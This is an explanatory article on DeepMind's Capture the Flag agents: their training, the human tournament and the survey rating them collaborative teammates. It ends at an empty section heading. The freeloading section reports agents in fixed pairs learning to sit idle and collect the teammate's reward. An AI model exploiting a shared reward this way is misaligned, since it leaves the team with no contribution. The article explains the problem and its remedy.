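# DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents as teammates of human players

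## What were the Capture the Flag agents, and what was said about them as teammates?

For The Win (FTW) is a set of software agents that learned to play Capture the Flag, a team game, in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence laboratory with the same parent company as Google, announced the agents in July 2018. By then it had surveyed 40 people who had played both with and against them. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's blog post on the project, reported that the agents "were rated more collaborative than human participants". The post gives no other details of the survey.

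This claim is about what the agents were like to play alongside, not how skilled they were. Programs had already beaten the best human players at chess and Go, but those games have no teammates, so the question never came up. Capture the Flag is played in teams, and what the players could have meant by their answers depends a good deal on how the game works.

### The rules

DeepMind trained its agents on matches of two players against two, in which each team has a base and a flag, and the team that captures more flags in five minutes wins. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) set out the full rules in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, the preprint that accompanied the announcement. To score, a player touches the flag at the opposing base to pick it up, carries it home and runs into their own team's flag, which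 must be safe at its base.

Players defend by tagging opponents with a gadget that fires at a distance. A tagged player drops on the spot any flag they are carrying, and re-enters the game (respawns) at their own base after a delay. The dropped flag returns to its base immediately if a player from the team that owns it touches it first, but an opponent who gets there first can pick it up and continue towards a capture.

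These rules make attack and defence depend on each other. If each team has stolen the other's flag, neither carrier can score, even in their own base, until someone tags the enemy carrier and touches the dropped flag. A carrier who chases the other risks losing the flag they hold, so in a team of two the partner is better placed to do it. According to The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019), a new flag appears at the opposing base the moment a team captures the old one, and the agents learned to race there when a teammate was about to score.

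### DeepMind's version of Quake III Arena

The matches ran in DeepMind Lab, research software that DeepMind built from Quake III Arena, a commercial shooting game released in 1999. DeepMind changed the game's appearance to make it look less violent. For example, players tag opponents with a gadget that fires discs, in place of the original's railgun. The blog post describes the changes as aesthetic and says all the game mechanics were kept. That is accurate for the core rules, but the research matches were also simpler than the commercial game. DeepMind did not use professional tournament maps, with the full range of gadgets and items to pick up, until later experiments.

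The bigger change was that DeepMind varied the map layout from match to match, whereas a player of the commercial game can learn a favourite map by heart. For indoor matches, a program placed rooms of random size on a square grid 13 or 17 cells wide, filled the gaps with maze-like corridors and removed the dead ends. It then joined half of the map to a reversed copy of itself, so both teams had the same ground to cover. Finally, it rotated the whole map by a random amount, because agents might otherwise have used the sky to tell which way they were facing. The outdoor maps were hilly, with boulders and cacti, and came from a set of 1,000 that DeepMind had generated in advance.

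DeepMind wanted agents that could find their way around any map instead of memorising routes. When a person and an agent played on the same team, the map was new to both. This matters for the survey because the agent's usefulness as a teammate did not come from already knowing the map.

### How an agent plays and learns

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The FTW agent's policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many numbers that are adjusted during training. Fifteen times a second, the network receives an 84-by-84-pixel colour image of its own player's view and outputs one of 540 possible actions. Each action combines one of five options for turning, three for looking up or down, three for stepping sideways, three for moving forwards or backwards, and two each for tagging and jumping. For example, if an opponent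 with a stolen flag comes into the middle of the picture, a good policy makes tagging very likely. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that an agent has no access to what its teammate sees, which is also true of a human player.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The New York Times gave the example that if an agent in this game repeatedly earns more points by heading for the opponents' base just before its teammate scores, training strengthens that habit. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ discounts later rewards. DeepMind set γ to 0.99, so at fifteen steps a second, a point five seconds away counts for a little under half a point now.

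The simplest way to give an agent teammates and opponents during training is self-play, in which they are all copies of the agent. In a two-against-two match, the same policy then controls all four players. If that policy tends to rush for the enemy flag and leave its own unguarded, both teams do so, and the agent gets no practice against a careful defender. DeepMind trained some comparison agents this way, but the FTW agents learned in a population of 30 different agents that played with and against each other.

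The members of an ad hoc team have not practised or agreed on a plan together. Human players in DeepMind's tournament played in such teams. Each got a randomly chosen teammate, could not talk, and had to work out from the screen whether the other player was going for the flag or staying to guard. Researchers had studied the problem for some years before DeepMind took it up, and a 2010 paper by Peter Stone and colleagues describes it as collaboration without pre-coordination. Jaderberg and colleagues defined it for their game as finding a policy that maximises the probability that the agent's team wins, given the policies of everyone else in the match and the map. This objective does not include how a teammate experiences the partnership, so if people found the agents collaborative, that was a by-product of training them to win.

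The agents were small networks by later standards, able to run on the ordinary processors of the human players' desktop computers, and they had no language. More recent agents use language to work with others. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that wrote their own programs and coordinated by chat, and Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduced a game companion that follows instructions in ordinary language.

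### Why team games looked hard in 2018

Before the Capture the Flag agents, reinforcement learning had done best with a single agent or with two players taking turns. MIT Technology Review's *A team of AI algorithms just crushed humans* (2018) called teamwork a new direction for the field, because algorithms typically operated independently. Programs already played simulated robot football in teams, and some used learning, but their designers had divided up the task by hand, controlled the players centrally or supplied numerical descriptions of the field instead of images. According to Jaderberg and colleagues' preprint, methods that learn everything from raw input had not yet succeeded in games that combine teamwork with competition.

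One difficulty is that all the agents are learning at once. Suppose an agent learns to guard its base because its teammate always attacks. After some thousands of matches, the teammate may have learned to guard as well, leaving nobody to attack. The first agent's habit is now a bad one, although neither the rules nor its own behavior has changed. In the blog post's words, "with co-adapting agents the world is constantly changing".

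Limited sight added to the difficulty. Each player could see only one corridor or hillside at a time, and the agents had no way to exchange messages outside the game. An agent had to infer where its teammate was and who held which flag from glimpses, a few status signs on the screen and what its network had retained from the last few minutes.

Each player takes 4,500 actions in a five-minute match, but the whole team gets one result, so it is hard to tell who deserves the credit. With DeepMind's discount, the reward for a win is worth 0.99 to the power of 4,500 at the first step, a number with nineteen zeros after the decimal point. This helps explain why a comparison agent that received only the final result did not learn to play. A shared result also rewards a player who contributes nothing. When DeepMind trained agents in fixed pairs, Jaderberg told the reporter Donna Lu, one of the two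 could become "a freeloader and just sit in the corner and do nothing". Lu (2019) reported in *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players* that the remedy was to keep changing the pairs.

OpenAI also got past these obstacles. A week before DeepMind's announcement, it had shown five cooperating networks that were beating amateurs at Dota 2, a more complicated team game, and by April 2019 its agents had beaten a team of five of the world's best players. DeepMind's report stood out for its discussion of mixed teams of people and machines.

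### Publication, and how the finding travelled

The preprint and the first version of the blog post appeared in July 2018. The peer-reviewed paper, *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, became available on 30 May 2019 and was in the issue of *Science* dated 31 May. DeepMind also added two parts to the blog post on 30 May. One described response-delayed agents, which DeepMind had trained to see the game 267 milliseconds late so that their reactions would be comparable to a person's. The other covered the extension to the full commercial game.

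The survey predates the later work on delayed agents, although the post now carries a 2019 date. *DeepMind's AI Is Now Beating Humans at Quake* (Kelleher, 2018) reported the survey result in *Fortune* on 3 July 2018, the day of the announcement, when DeepMind had published nothing about delayed agents. Lu's article for *New Scientist* mistakenly places the 267-millisecond delay in the tournament where two agents captured 16 more flags per game than two humans, a figure already in the 2018 preprint. The agents in that first tournament reacted at full speed, which may have affected what their teammates liked about them.

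The reports also differed in wording. Kelleher stayed close to DeepMind's wording, writing that players had rated the agents "more collaborative teammates than other humans". The same month, MIT Technology Review reported players saying that the programs were "better teammates than most people". In May 2019, Lu reported that people preferred to play with the machines, and Wojciech Czarnecki of DeepMind suggested that this might be because the agents were more goal-directed and cooperative. These claims differ, since a player might call one teammate more collaborative and still think another is better or more fun. The sentence in the blog post supports only the claim that players rated the agents more collaborative.

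Some researchers doubted that "collaborative" was the right word for the agents. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told The New York Times that the agents were not really collaborating, since they only responded to what was happening in the game and did not exchange messages as human players do. This is a fair description of the agents but a weaker objection to the survey, because DeepMind had forbidden the human players to communicate too. By Riedl's standard, nobody in the tournament collaborated, yet the players still distinguished between their teammates. Jaderberg declined to define teamwork and pointed instead to an agent that waits in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, which in his view "is only possible if it is relying on its teammates".

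Neither of them establishes whether the players had noticed how the agents moved around their partners or simply that teams with an agent tended to win. It is also unclear how much one survey of 40 gamers can show, especially since DeepMind published its result as a single comparison. The agents had learned to cooperate only with other machines, in a contest where helping a teammate usually also helped win the match, so it is uncertain whether that kind of cooperation extends to people.

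## How were the agents trained to play with teammates they had never met?

DeepMind trained the FTW agents only in matches with one another, using no recordings of human play. The agents met people and the scripted bots that come with Quake III Arena only in evaluation matches, and they did not learn from those matches. Any skill they had at working with a human partner therefore came from practice with one another and from a few decisions DeepMind made about which events to reward and which agents to put together.

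### The objective

Jaderberg and colleagues expressed the goal of the training as a probability:

P(π₀'s team wins | ω, π₀, π₁, π₂, π₃)

π (pi) stands for a policy. In a two-against-two match, π₀ is the agent's own policy, π₁ is its teammate's, and π₂ and π₃ are the opponents'. ω (omega) stands for the map and the random numbers that determine the match's chance events, and the vertical bar means "given". A win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and a coin toss settles a draw. The probability is the average of these results over all the ways the four policies could play out the match.

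Training an agent changes only its own policy, π₀. DeepMind's objective was the probability of winning, averaged over many maps and many choices of the other three players. This average favours agents that adapt to their partners, but only to the kinds of partner that appear in training. Suppose one policy always attacks. It wins 80% of its matches with a partner who defends, but only 40% with a partner who also attacks. If both kinds of partner are equally common, its average is 60%. A second policy watches which way its partner goes and takes the other job, and it wins 70% of the time with either partner. The second policy does better on DeepMind's objective, although the first is the better choice for anyone who can count on a defender.

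### Why the match result was not enough

To pursue this objective, DeepMind trained a comparison agent that was rewarded only at the end of each match, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A plot in Jaderberg and colleagues' blog post shows that throughout training, the agent's skill stayed close to that of one that picks its actions at random.

The reward comes after a long delay, and it is hard to tell which actions earned it. An untrained player also has to find the opposing base in a maze, touch the flag and carry it home before it has done anything worth rewarding. Two teams of such players probably draw most of their matches without a capture.

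Quake III Arena already awards points for smaller achievements, such as picking up a flag, and these come much more often than wins. The difficulty is that the game's designers chose the points for a scoreboard. A player who collects a lot of them does not necessarily help the team win. DeepMind therefore let each FTW agent have its own conversion from game events to rewards:

r = w(ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the signal that an event has occurred, r is the resulting internal reward, and w is a table with one number for each of 13 events. DeepMind decided in advance which events were good (+) and which were bad (−), and training determined the sizes of the rewards.

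| Event | Sign | Points in Quake III Arena |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures a flag | + | 6 |
| The agent picks up a flag | + | 1 |
| The agent returns its own team's flag | + | 1 |
| A teammate captures a flag | + | 5 |
| A teammate picks up a flag | + | 0 |
| A teammate returns the team's flag | + | 0 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has a flag | + | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has no flag | + | 1 |
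| An opponent tags the agent while it has a flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent while it has no flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents capture a flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up a flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return their own flag | − | 0 |

Rewarding lesser events helps because the later reward for a capture is heavily discounted. If an agent trained on the game's own points picks up a flag twenty seconds from home, it gets 1 point at once. The capture is worth 6 points but comes 300 steps later, so with DeepMind's discount of 0.99 per step, it adds only about 0.3 at the moment of the pick-up. Without the point for the pick-up, the agent would have very little incentive to touch the flag.

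Three of the events concern what a teammate does. Under the game's own points, an agent gets nothing for a teammate's pick-ups and returns, but it gets 5 points for a teammate's capture, compared with 6 for its own. An agent trained on these points therefore gains nearly as much from helping a teammate capture the flag as from capturing it itself. The game's points include no penalties, so the agent loses no points when an opponent captures the flag, although that hurts the team's result as much as a capture by its own side helps it.

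FTW agents could learn to value a teammate's captures. DeepMind set the starting size of each reward at random between 0.1 and 10, separately for each agent, and let it change during training. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture both roughly doubled. Jaderberg and colleagues plotted only these three values over training, and none of them concerns a teammate, so it is unclear whether the finished agents valued a teammate's capture more or less than their own.

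Each adjustment raised or lowered an event's value by 20%, so the value's sign could never change. DeepMind had therefore ensured before training began that an FTW agent would always value a teammate's success. The blog post describes the agents as learning "all from a single reinforcement signal per match", and IEEE Spectrum's *deep mind gets software agents to work together* calls the process totally unsupervised. Nobody showed the agents how to play, but both descriptions leave out that people had picked the 13 events and sorted them into good and bad.

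### Two levels of learning

The training had an inner and an outer level. At the inner level, reinforcement learning adjusted an agent's policy to collect as much internal reward as possible, with later rewards discounted:

J_inner = expected value of w(ρ₀) + γw(ρ₁) + γ²w(ρ₂) + …

The outer level optimized J_outer, the probability that the agent's team wins, averaged over maps and co-players. It replaced weaker agents' policies with copies of stronger agents' policies. It also adjusted the table w and hyperparameters, which are learning settings such as how far the network changes after each batch of experience.

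For example, two agents might differ only in their reward table, w. One gets a high reward for picking up flags, and the other a heavy penalty when the opponents score. Reinforcement learning trains each agent to earn its own rewards, so the first gets good at taking flags and the second at defending. If the defender's teams win more matches, the outer level copies the defender's policy and reward table to other agents.

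The inner level ran much faster than the outer one. DeepMind ran 1,920 matches at once. The system collected each player's experience in stretches of 100 steps, just under seven seconds of play, and updated the network after every 32 stretches. Each agent learned separately from its own experience, with no central controller for the team. By the end, every agent had played about 450,000 matches, which Lu put at roughly four years of continuous play.

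### Replacing weaker agents

DeepMind used population-based training for the outer level, training many agents at once and replacing weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the method as a way to tune hyperparameters during training instead of fixing them beforehand. DeepMind (2017) reported that the method matched or beat existing results in the time of a single training run. In Capture the Flag, it also had to tune the internal rewards, and the standard of success kept changing because each agent's results depended on 29 others that were also improving.

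Every so often, the training program compared two agents from the population of 30. It used their Elo ratings, which are skill scores that translate into probabilities of winning, to estimate how often a team made up only of the first agent would beat a team made up only of the second. If the gap was wide enough, the program replaced the weaker agent's network, reward table and hyperparameters with copies of the stronger one's. Most of the copied settings then had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%. If that chance applied to each value separately, about half of all copies kept all 13 rewards unchanged. The updated agent then played at least 1,000 matches before its settings could change again.

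It is unclear how much weaker an agent had to be before it copied a stronger one. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that the losing agent copied the better one if an agent's estimated chance of winning was below 70%. Taken literally, this condition is always met, since the weaker of two agents can never have more than a 50% chance. They may have meant that the stronger agent needed at least a 70% chance, which would leave the weaker one with 30% or less. Cosmos' *AI learns multi-player video game* describes underperforming agents being replaced by mutated offspring, which fits either reading.

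A DeepMind project on simulated football had a clearer rule for replacing agents. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 agents by much the same method and replaced an agent with a copy of another when its expected win rate against that agent fell below 47%. If a similarly slight disadvantage led to replacement in Capture the Flag, copying was common and would have affected how varied the agents' partners were. Straight after a replacement, two members of the population have the same network, so a match between them is close to self-play. Jaderberg and colleagues listed the general difficulty of keeping a population diverse among the limits of their method.

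### Choosing players for a match

For each training match, the program picked one agent at random and then three others whose skill was likely to be close to it. Each candidate's chance of selection was proportional to a weight:

weight = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / 2σ²)

In this formula, p is the estimated probability that the first agent would beat the candidate, and σ (sigma), which DeepMind set to 1/6, controls how quickly the weight falls as the two become less evenly matched. An equal candidate has p = 0.5 and a weight of 1. If the first agent would beat the candidate 75% of the time, the weight is exp(−0.25² / (2σ²)), or about 0.32, so this candidate is about a third as likely to be chosen as an equal one. At 90%, the weight drops to 0.06. The weights are the same for stronger candidates, so one that would beat the first agent 75% of the time also gets 0.32.

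DeepMind matched agents of similar skill because it reasoned that they would learn little from a match whose result was predictable. The program assigned the four chosen agents to teams at random, so skill affected the choice of teammates as well as opponents, and no agent played with or against itself. In their football game, Liu and colleagues drew all four players with equal probability, regardless of skill, which exposes an agent to a wider range of partners but also produces more lopsided matches.

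Matching agents with teammates of similar skill also limited the kinds of partner they learned to play with. According to the learning curve in Jaderberg and colleagues' blog post, the FTW agents overtook the average human player after about 100,000 matches and strong human players after about 180,000. For the remaining 270,000 or so, a typical agent's teammates were agents already better than people, so it had little recent practice with partners of human ability, let alone partners who made human mistakes.

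### Freeloaders

Max Jaderberg told Lu that one agent in a fixed pair could turn into a freeloader. This can happen because an agent gets rewarded when its teammate scores, whether or not it helped. If one agent learns faster, the other can keep getting rewards by staying out of the way.

Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem with team rewards, which Matthew Hausknecht had observed earlier. When one agent finds a reasonable way to play before its teammate does, the teammate's experiments tend to interfere with the first agent's play and lower their shared reward. Reinforcement learning then discourages the teammate from experimenting, so it never learns what it could have contributed.

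Changing the pairs does not remove the reward for a teammate's capture, so an idle agent can still benefit in any one match. Over many matches, though, changing the pairs makes it possible to distinguish an idle agent from its partners by their results. Two agents that always play together win and lose the same matches, so a rating based on results cannot reflect their separate contributions. When the pairs are mixed, an idle agent leaves each partner to play alone against two opponents. Its teams lose more often than those partners do with other teammates, so its rating falls and the replacement rule eventually overwrites it. An agent also gains less from being idle when its next partner may be idle too.

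This plausibly explains why mixing the pairs helped, but DeepMind published no measurements to support it. None of the comparison agents in Jaderberg and colleagues' preprint trained in fixed pairs, and Jaderberg does not say in the remark how often freeloading occurred. Lu mentions a second remedy, making the agents play in different environments.

### Fast and slow memory

A player who can see only one corridor needs to remember where things were and keep to a plan for more than a fraction of a second. The FTW agent's network has two parts that carry information forward in time, a fast one that updates at every step and a slow one that updates once every several steps. DeepMind started the slow part's interval at between 5 and 20 steps, or roughly 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, and population-based training then adjusted it.

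The slow part predicts how the agent's internal summary of the situation will develop until the next slow update. The fast part revises the summary as new images arrive. Training rewards the agent for points but subtracts a penalty for the distance between the two:

expected reward − D(Q‖P)

P is the slow part's prediction, Q is the fast part's revised version, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty discourages the agent from changing its summary without good cause. An agent heading for the opposing base is therefore less likely to turn round because of a single unhelpful image, but the sudden appearance of an opponent can still outweigh the penalty. The network also has a separate memory store that it can write to during a match and read from later.

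### What each component added

To find out which of these ideas mattered, DeepMind trained agents that lacked some of them. Researchers call such a comparison an ablation. The five agents formed a sequence:

| Agent | Other players in training | Reward | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Match result | One speed |
| Self-play with game points | Copies of itself | Quake III Arena points | One speed |
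| Population with game points | Other agents | Quake III Arena points | One speed |
| FTW without the slow part | Other agents | Internal rewards | One speed |
| FTW | Other agents | Internal rewards | Two speeds and memory store |

To measure skill, DeepMind drew the players for each match at random from everyone being tested, so the agents had to play with unfamiliar teammates and against unfamiliar opponents. The full FTW agent had the highest Elo rating, at nearly 1,600 on the scale in Jaderberg and colleagues' blog post. Agents trained by self-play with game points levelled off below strong human players, and those trained by self-play on the match result alone stayed at about 500, the same level as random play. In a separate test of carrying flags without opponents, each successive version scored higher, from self-play with game points to the full agent.

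The game points made the largest qualitative difference, because the agents learned nothing without them. Internal rewards then improved on the points that the game's designers had chosen by hand. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in football, where population-based training shifted the agents' rewards away from quick individual gains and towards the result of the match. Their agents chased the ball at first and later showed signs of cooperation, although none of the individual rewards were for cooperating. This makes it less likely that the success of internal rewards was peculiar to Capture the Flag.

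The ablations tell us less about the effect of training with varied teammates. Moving from self-play to a population gives an agent a variety of teammates, but it also introduces copying of stronger agents and automatic hyperparameter tuning. Any improvement could therefore come mostly from better tuning. DeepMind could have separated the two effects by tuning a population in the same way while having each agent play only with copies of itself, but the ablations did not include this test.

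## What happened when people played with and against the agents?

DeepMind tested its agents with human partners in a tournament for 40people who had all played first-person video games. It also asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in the agents, and later trained agents with delayed responses to find out how much of the original agents' success came from fast reactions.

### The tournament

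The 40 people came in five groups of eight. Jaderberg and colleagues explained the rules, then had them play two practice games against Quake III Arena's scripted bots, set to the middle of five skill levels. Each person then played seven games in ad hoc teams on newly generated indoor maps. DeepMind drew the teammates and opponents at random from the other people, the FTW agents and a simpler version of those agents without the slow part of the network. It did not tell the players which of the others were agents.

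Each person played nine five-minute games, 45 minutes in total, while each agent had already played about 450,000 matches on maps of this kind. Most of the players were probably still getting used to the game, whatever their experience with other games.

The tournament was also small for the number of comparisons it contained. Forty people played seven games each, so at most 280 matches involved a person, and fewer if some of those matches included two to four people. Three kinds of player can form six kinds of pair, which gives 15 possible match-ups with at least one person in them. Even 280 matches would average fewer than 19 per match-up.

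Jaderberg and colleagues pooled the people into two groups to estimate their ratings, because there were few games and the players' skill varied widely. They called the best 20% strong and the other 80% average. A "strong human" in DeepMind's results is therefore one of the eight best players in this sample, a much lower standard than a professional. Some of the eight may also have been lucky, since seven games are not many to judge a player by.

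### Wins and captures

In five-minute matches between two people and two FTW agents, the people captured on average 16 fewer flags than the agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these human–agent teams won 5% of the time.

PC Gamer's *The AI that kicked ass at Quake 3 CTF* correctly reports this last result, that people beat two agents only with an agent's help. Some readers misunderstood it, including Kotaku Australia, which reported that a team of one person and one agent had a five per cent greater chance of winning than a team of two agents. Human–agent teams did outperform teams of two people, according to Lu, so they ranked between all-human and all-agent teams.

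PC Gamer's *Quake 3 bots play 450,000 games of Capture the Flag* gave win probabilities that make the gap look smaller: 74% for teams of agents, 52% for skilled people and 43% for average people. The article attributed these figures to the tournament, but they more likely come from a broader evaluation, in which DeepMind mixed FTW agents, weaker agents, scripted bots and people, and varied the map and team sizes. They cannot be results of people against agents, since skilled people did not win half of those matches. If they do come from the broader evaluation, the 52% means that skilled people won about half their matches against this mixed field. PC Gamer also reported 64% for teams of four agents, so the agents still won most of their matches in teams larger than those they had trained in.

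Teams of humans and agents occasionally won, and Jaderberg and colleagues concluded from this that the agents could cooperate with teammates they had never seen, such as people. Whether this follows depends on how much can be inferred about a team's members from its results.

### How DeepMind rated teams

Elo ratings come from chess, where one player faces another. DeepMind extended them to teams by assuming that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings:

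P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the blue team's total rating minus the red team's. If the totals are equal, d is 0 and each team has a 50% chance of winning. If both blue players are rated 100 points above their opponents, d is 200 and blue wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. If only one of them has that advantage and the other is rated the same as their opponent, d is 100 and the probability is about 64%.

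DeepMind chose the ratings that made the actual match results most likely, counting a draw as half a win. Only differences between ratings affect the predicted results, so DeepMind fixed the rating of one of the scripted bots at 1,000 as a reference point.

This formula cannot account for how well two players work together. Suppose that a team of one attacker and one defender wins 75% of its matches against two attackers, who leave their flag unguarded, and also 75% against two defenders, who rarely score. A 75% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 191 points, so a defender's rating would have to be 191 points higher than an attacker's to fit the first result and 191 points lower to fit the second, which is impossible. The best compromise is to rate attackers and defenders equally, which wrongly gives both teams a 50% chance in every match. The formula would need an extra term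 for each pair of players, positive if they do better together than their separate ratings predict.

The formula is still useful for interpreting the 5% chance of winning, which corresponds to a deficit of about 512 points. Both teams included an agent, so the deficit is the difference between the person and the other team's second agent. Two people would then be about 1,023 points behind two agents and would win roughly one match in 360. The tournament had room for at most 140 matches between two people and two agents, so the most likely number of wins for the people was zero.

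The agents were much stronger players than the people, which is enough to explain why a person did better with an agent than with another person, even if the agent took little notice of its partner. The 5% result is compatible with good cooperation between people and agents, but it is weak evidence for it.

Comparing the human–agent teams with both all-human and all-agent teams would be more informative. If a team's strength is the sum of its players' ratings, a human–agent team is halfway between two people and two agents. Its chance of beating two people should then equal two agents' chance of beating it, which is about 95% if we ignore draws. A much lower win rate against two people would suggest that people and agents hindered each other, and a higher one that they worked unusually well together. Jaderberg and colleagues did not base their conclusion on this comparison, and the tournament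 was probably too small for it. For example, if the human–agent teams' 5% win rate against two agents came from one win in 20 matches, their true chance of winning could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

### Speed and accuracy

Part of the agents' individual skill was physical, in the sense that they aimed better and reacted sooner than people can. DeepMind measured this at tagging:

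| Measure | FTW agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tag attempts that succeeded | 80% | 48% |
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Tags made from more than 5 map units away | 0.5% | 17% |

The times depend on which way the player was facing as well as on reaction speed. The clock started when an opponent entered the player's 90-degree field of view, but a tag could succeed only once the opponent was within a narrow cone at its centre. The player often had to turn first, but sometimes happened to be facing the right way already. The agents' successful tags came sooner on average than their attempts overall, presumably because their slower attempts missed more often.

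People had advantages too, with a sharper picture than the agents', refreshed 60 times a second instead of 15, and finer control over their movements. Jaderberg and colleagues suggested that these advantages were why people could tag opponents at long range and the agents almost never did.

To see how much the agents depended on their aim, DeepMind made some of their tags fail at random and had them play against the mid-level scripted bots. When their accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, slightly below the human level, their win rate dropped only from 100% to 90%. With accuracy similar to people's, they still beat the bots more often than people did. However, their average lead in flags was then about the same as people's, so better aim may explain much of the agents' winning margin, though not the wins themselves. The agents would probably have done better if they had been retrained with the handicap.

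Making some tags fail also delayed the agents' successful tags. Their win rate against the bots did not fall until the average time passed 375 milliseconds, and at 448 milliseconds it was 85%. Making still more tags fail did not slow the agents any further, so the experiment could not establish how they would have done at the human average of 627 milliseconds.

Response time did not clearly distinguish strong human players from average ones either. DeepMind found no statistically significant difference, but the strong group had only eight people, so DeepMind could easily have missed one.

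### Agents with a built-in delay

The response-delayed agents had their 267-millisecond lag throughout training. Adding that lag to the original agents' 258 milliseconds gives 525, close to the human average of 559 for an attempted tag. The comparison is rough, because an agent that trains with a delay can learn to anticipate where opponents will be.

Jaderberg and colleagues reported in the blog post that strong human players won 21% of their games against agents with delayed responses, and intermediate players won 12%. People and delayed agents made similar numbers of tags, so the agents no longer had an obvious advantage in tagging. The agents still won most games, and they captured, picked up and recovered flags more often than people did.

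This is better evidence than the earlier handicaps that the agents' success did not depend on superhuman reflexes. It also suggests that reflexes had mattered a good deal, since strong players now won about one game in five. But the two sets of results are not fully comparable, because people played alongside delayed agents as well as against them, and the blog post does not specify whether the winners had an agent on their side.

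### Two professional testers

The tournament players had little time to learn how the agents behaved, and they could not make plans together. DeepMind removed both restrictions for two professional games testers, who played as a team against the same pair of FTW agents and could talk freely. The preprint thanks Amir Sadik and Sarah York for taking part in this study. Sadik also co-wrote the paper that introduced DeepMind Lab, so at least one tester probably knew the software well.

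At first the testers played on a single complex map that the agents had not seen in training. They used some games just to explore, studied the routes the agents usually took, and drew maps of them. They then coordinated their flag runs by voice to avoid those routes. After six hours, they could win consistently.

DeepMind then generated a new map for every game, as it had in training, and the testers' method stopped working. Even after twelve hours of practice, they won only 25% of these games and drew 6.3%. Those percentages would fit as few as 16 games (four wins, one draw and eleven losses), so the estimate may be quite rough. IEEE Spectrum noted that the testers' success on the fixed map appeared only in a supplementary document, not in the *Science* paper itself.

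The blog post gives a win rate of 30% against delayed agents for "exploitability testers", presumably the same two people. That is only slightly better than their 25% against agents that reacted at full speed. The main obstacle for this pair seems to have been the changing maps, on which they could not prepare a detailed plan.

The testers' success on the fixed map exposed a limitation that also matters for a teammate. The testers learned from one game to the next, but the agents' policies no longer changed after training. An agent could respond to what an opponent did during a match, but it could not get used to an opponent or a partner over an evening of games. Only the human partner could learn between games. Someone who often played with an FTW agent could learn its favourite routes and plan around them, which might improve the partnership.

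### Playing with people, as opposed to beating them

These experiments leave little doubt that the agents were better at this game than the people DeepMind recruited, at least on unfamiliar maps, but they provide less evidence about how good the agents were as partners.

The agents had trained only with one another, so they might have come to rely on teammates who moved as they did. An agent that waited in the opponents' base for a capture its human partner never made, for example, could have been a worse teammate than another person. Lu's report that human–agent teams outperformed pairs of people suggests that any such reliance did not make the agents worse teammates than people. They remained useful when their partner was slower, less accurate and probably less predictable than any they had recently trained with.

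However, a strong agent can be a useful teammate without cooperating much, because a single player can score in Capture the Flag without help. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) accepts that training in a population can produce agents that cooperate with people in competitive team games, and cites DeepMind's work as the example. But it reports that the method still fails to produce reliable partners for unfamiliar people in games where all the players share one score and have no opponents. In those games, an agent cannot make up for poor coordination by outplaying opponents.

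A further comparison would have helped to separate skill from cooperation in Capture the Flag. Two people could have played against an agent whose human partner stood still. If the agent had won almost as often as it did with an active partner, that would have shown that the active partner contributed little.

The other would use agents from the point in training when they were about as strong as the average human player. DeepMind could have paired people with these agents and had each pair play against two people of the same rating. Neither team would have had an advantage in individual skill, so if the human–agent teams had won clearly more than half their matches, the most likely reason would be that the agents worked better with people than people did with one another.

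## What did the collaboration survey measure, and what could it show?

It is hard to tell a good partner from a good player by match results, so it helps to know what the people in the tournament thought of their teammates. DeepMind asked them but published almost nothing about how.

### What DeepMind published

Jaderberg and colleagues reported the survey in a single sentence of the blog post and did not give the question, the scale, the number of people who answered or the size of the difference. They described the tournament in much more detail in their preprint, down to the computers that ran the agents, but did not mention a survey in its main text or supplement.

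*Fortune*, MIT Technology Review and *New Scientist* all reported the survey result without figures. The IEEE Spectrum reporter used both the *Science* paper and a supplementary document for journalists, but described the matches against people without mentioning a survey.

The missing wording matters because a player might call a teammate "collaborative" for staying close by or just for capturing a lot of flags. Kevin McKee, whom the preprint thanks for help with the human experiments, later helped study such impressions separately. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022), McKee, Bai and Fiske had people play Coins, a game in which a player can collect coins at the other's expense, and rate how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" each agent was. Agents that valued the other player's reward seemed warmer, and agents that made no random moves seemed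 more competent. People can therefore judge a partner's intentions separately from its skill, but answers to a single question about collaboration could reflect either judgment.

The timing of the question also matters. If players rated their teammate after each match, DeepMind could look up later which teammates had been agents without ever telling the players. If it asked only at the end whether the agents or the people had been more collaborative, it first had to reveal which were which or let the players guess. The players would not have known which teammates were agents during the matches, but they may have known, or thought they knew, when they answered.

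### How the claim changed in retelling

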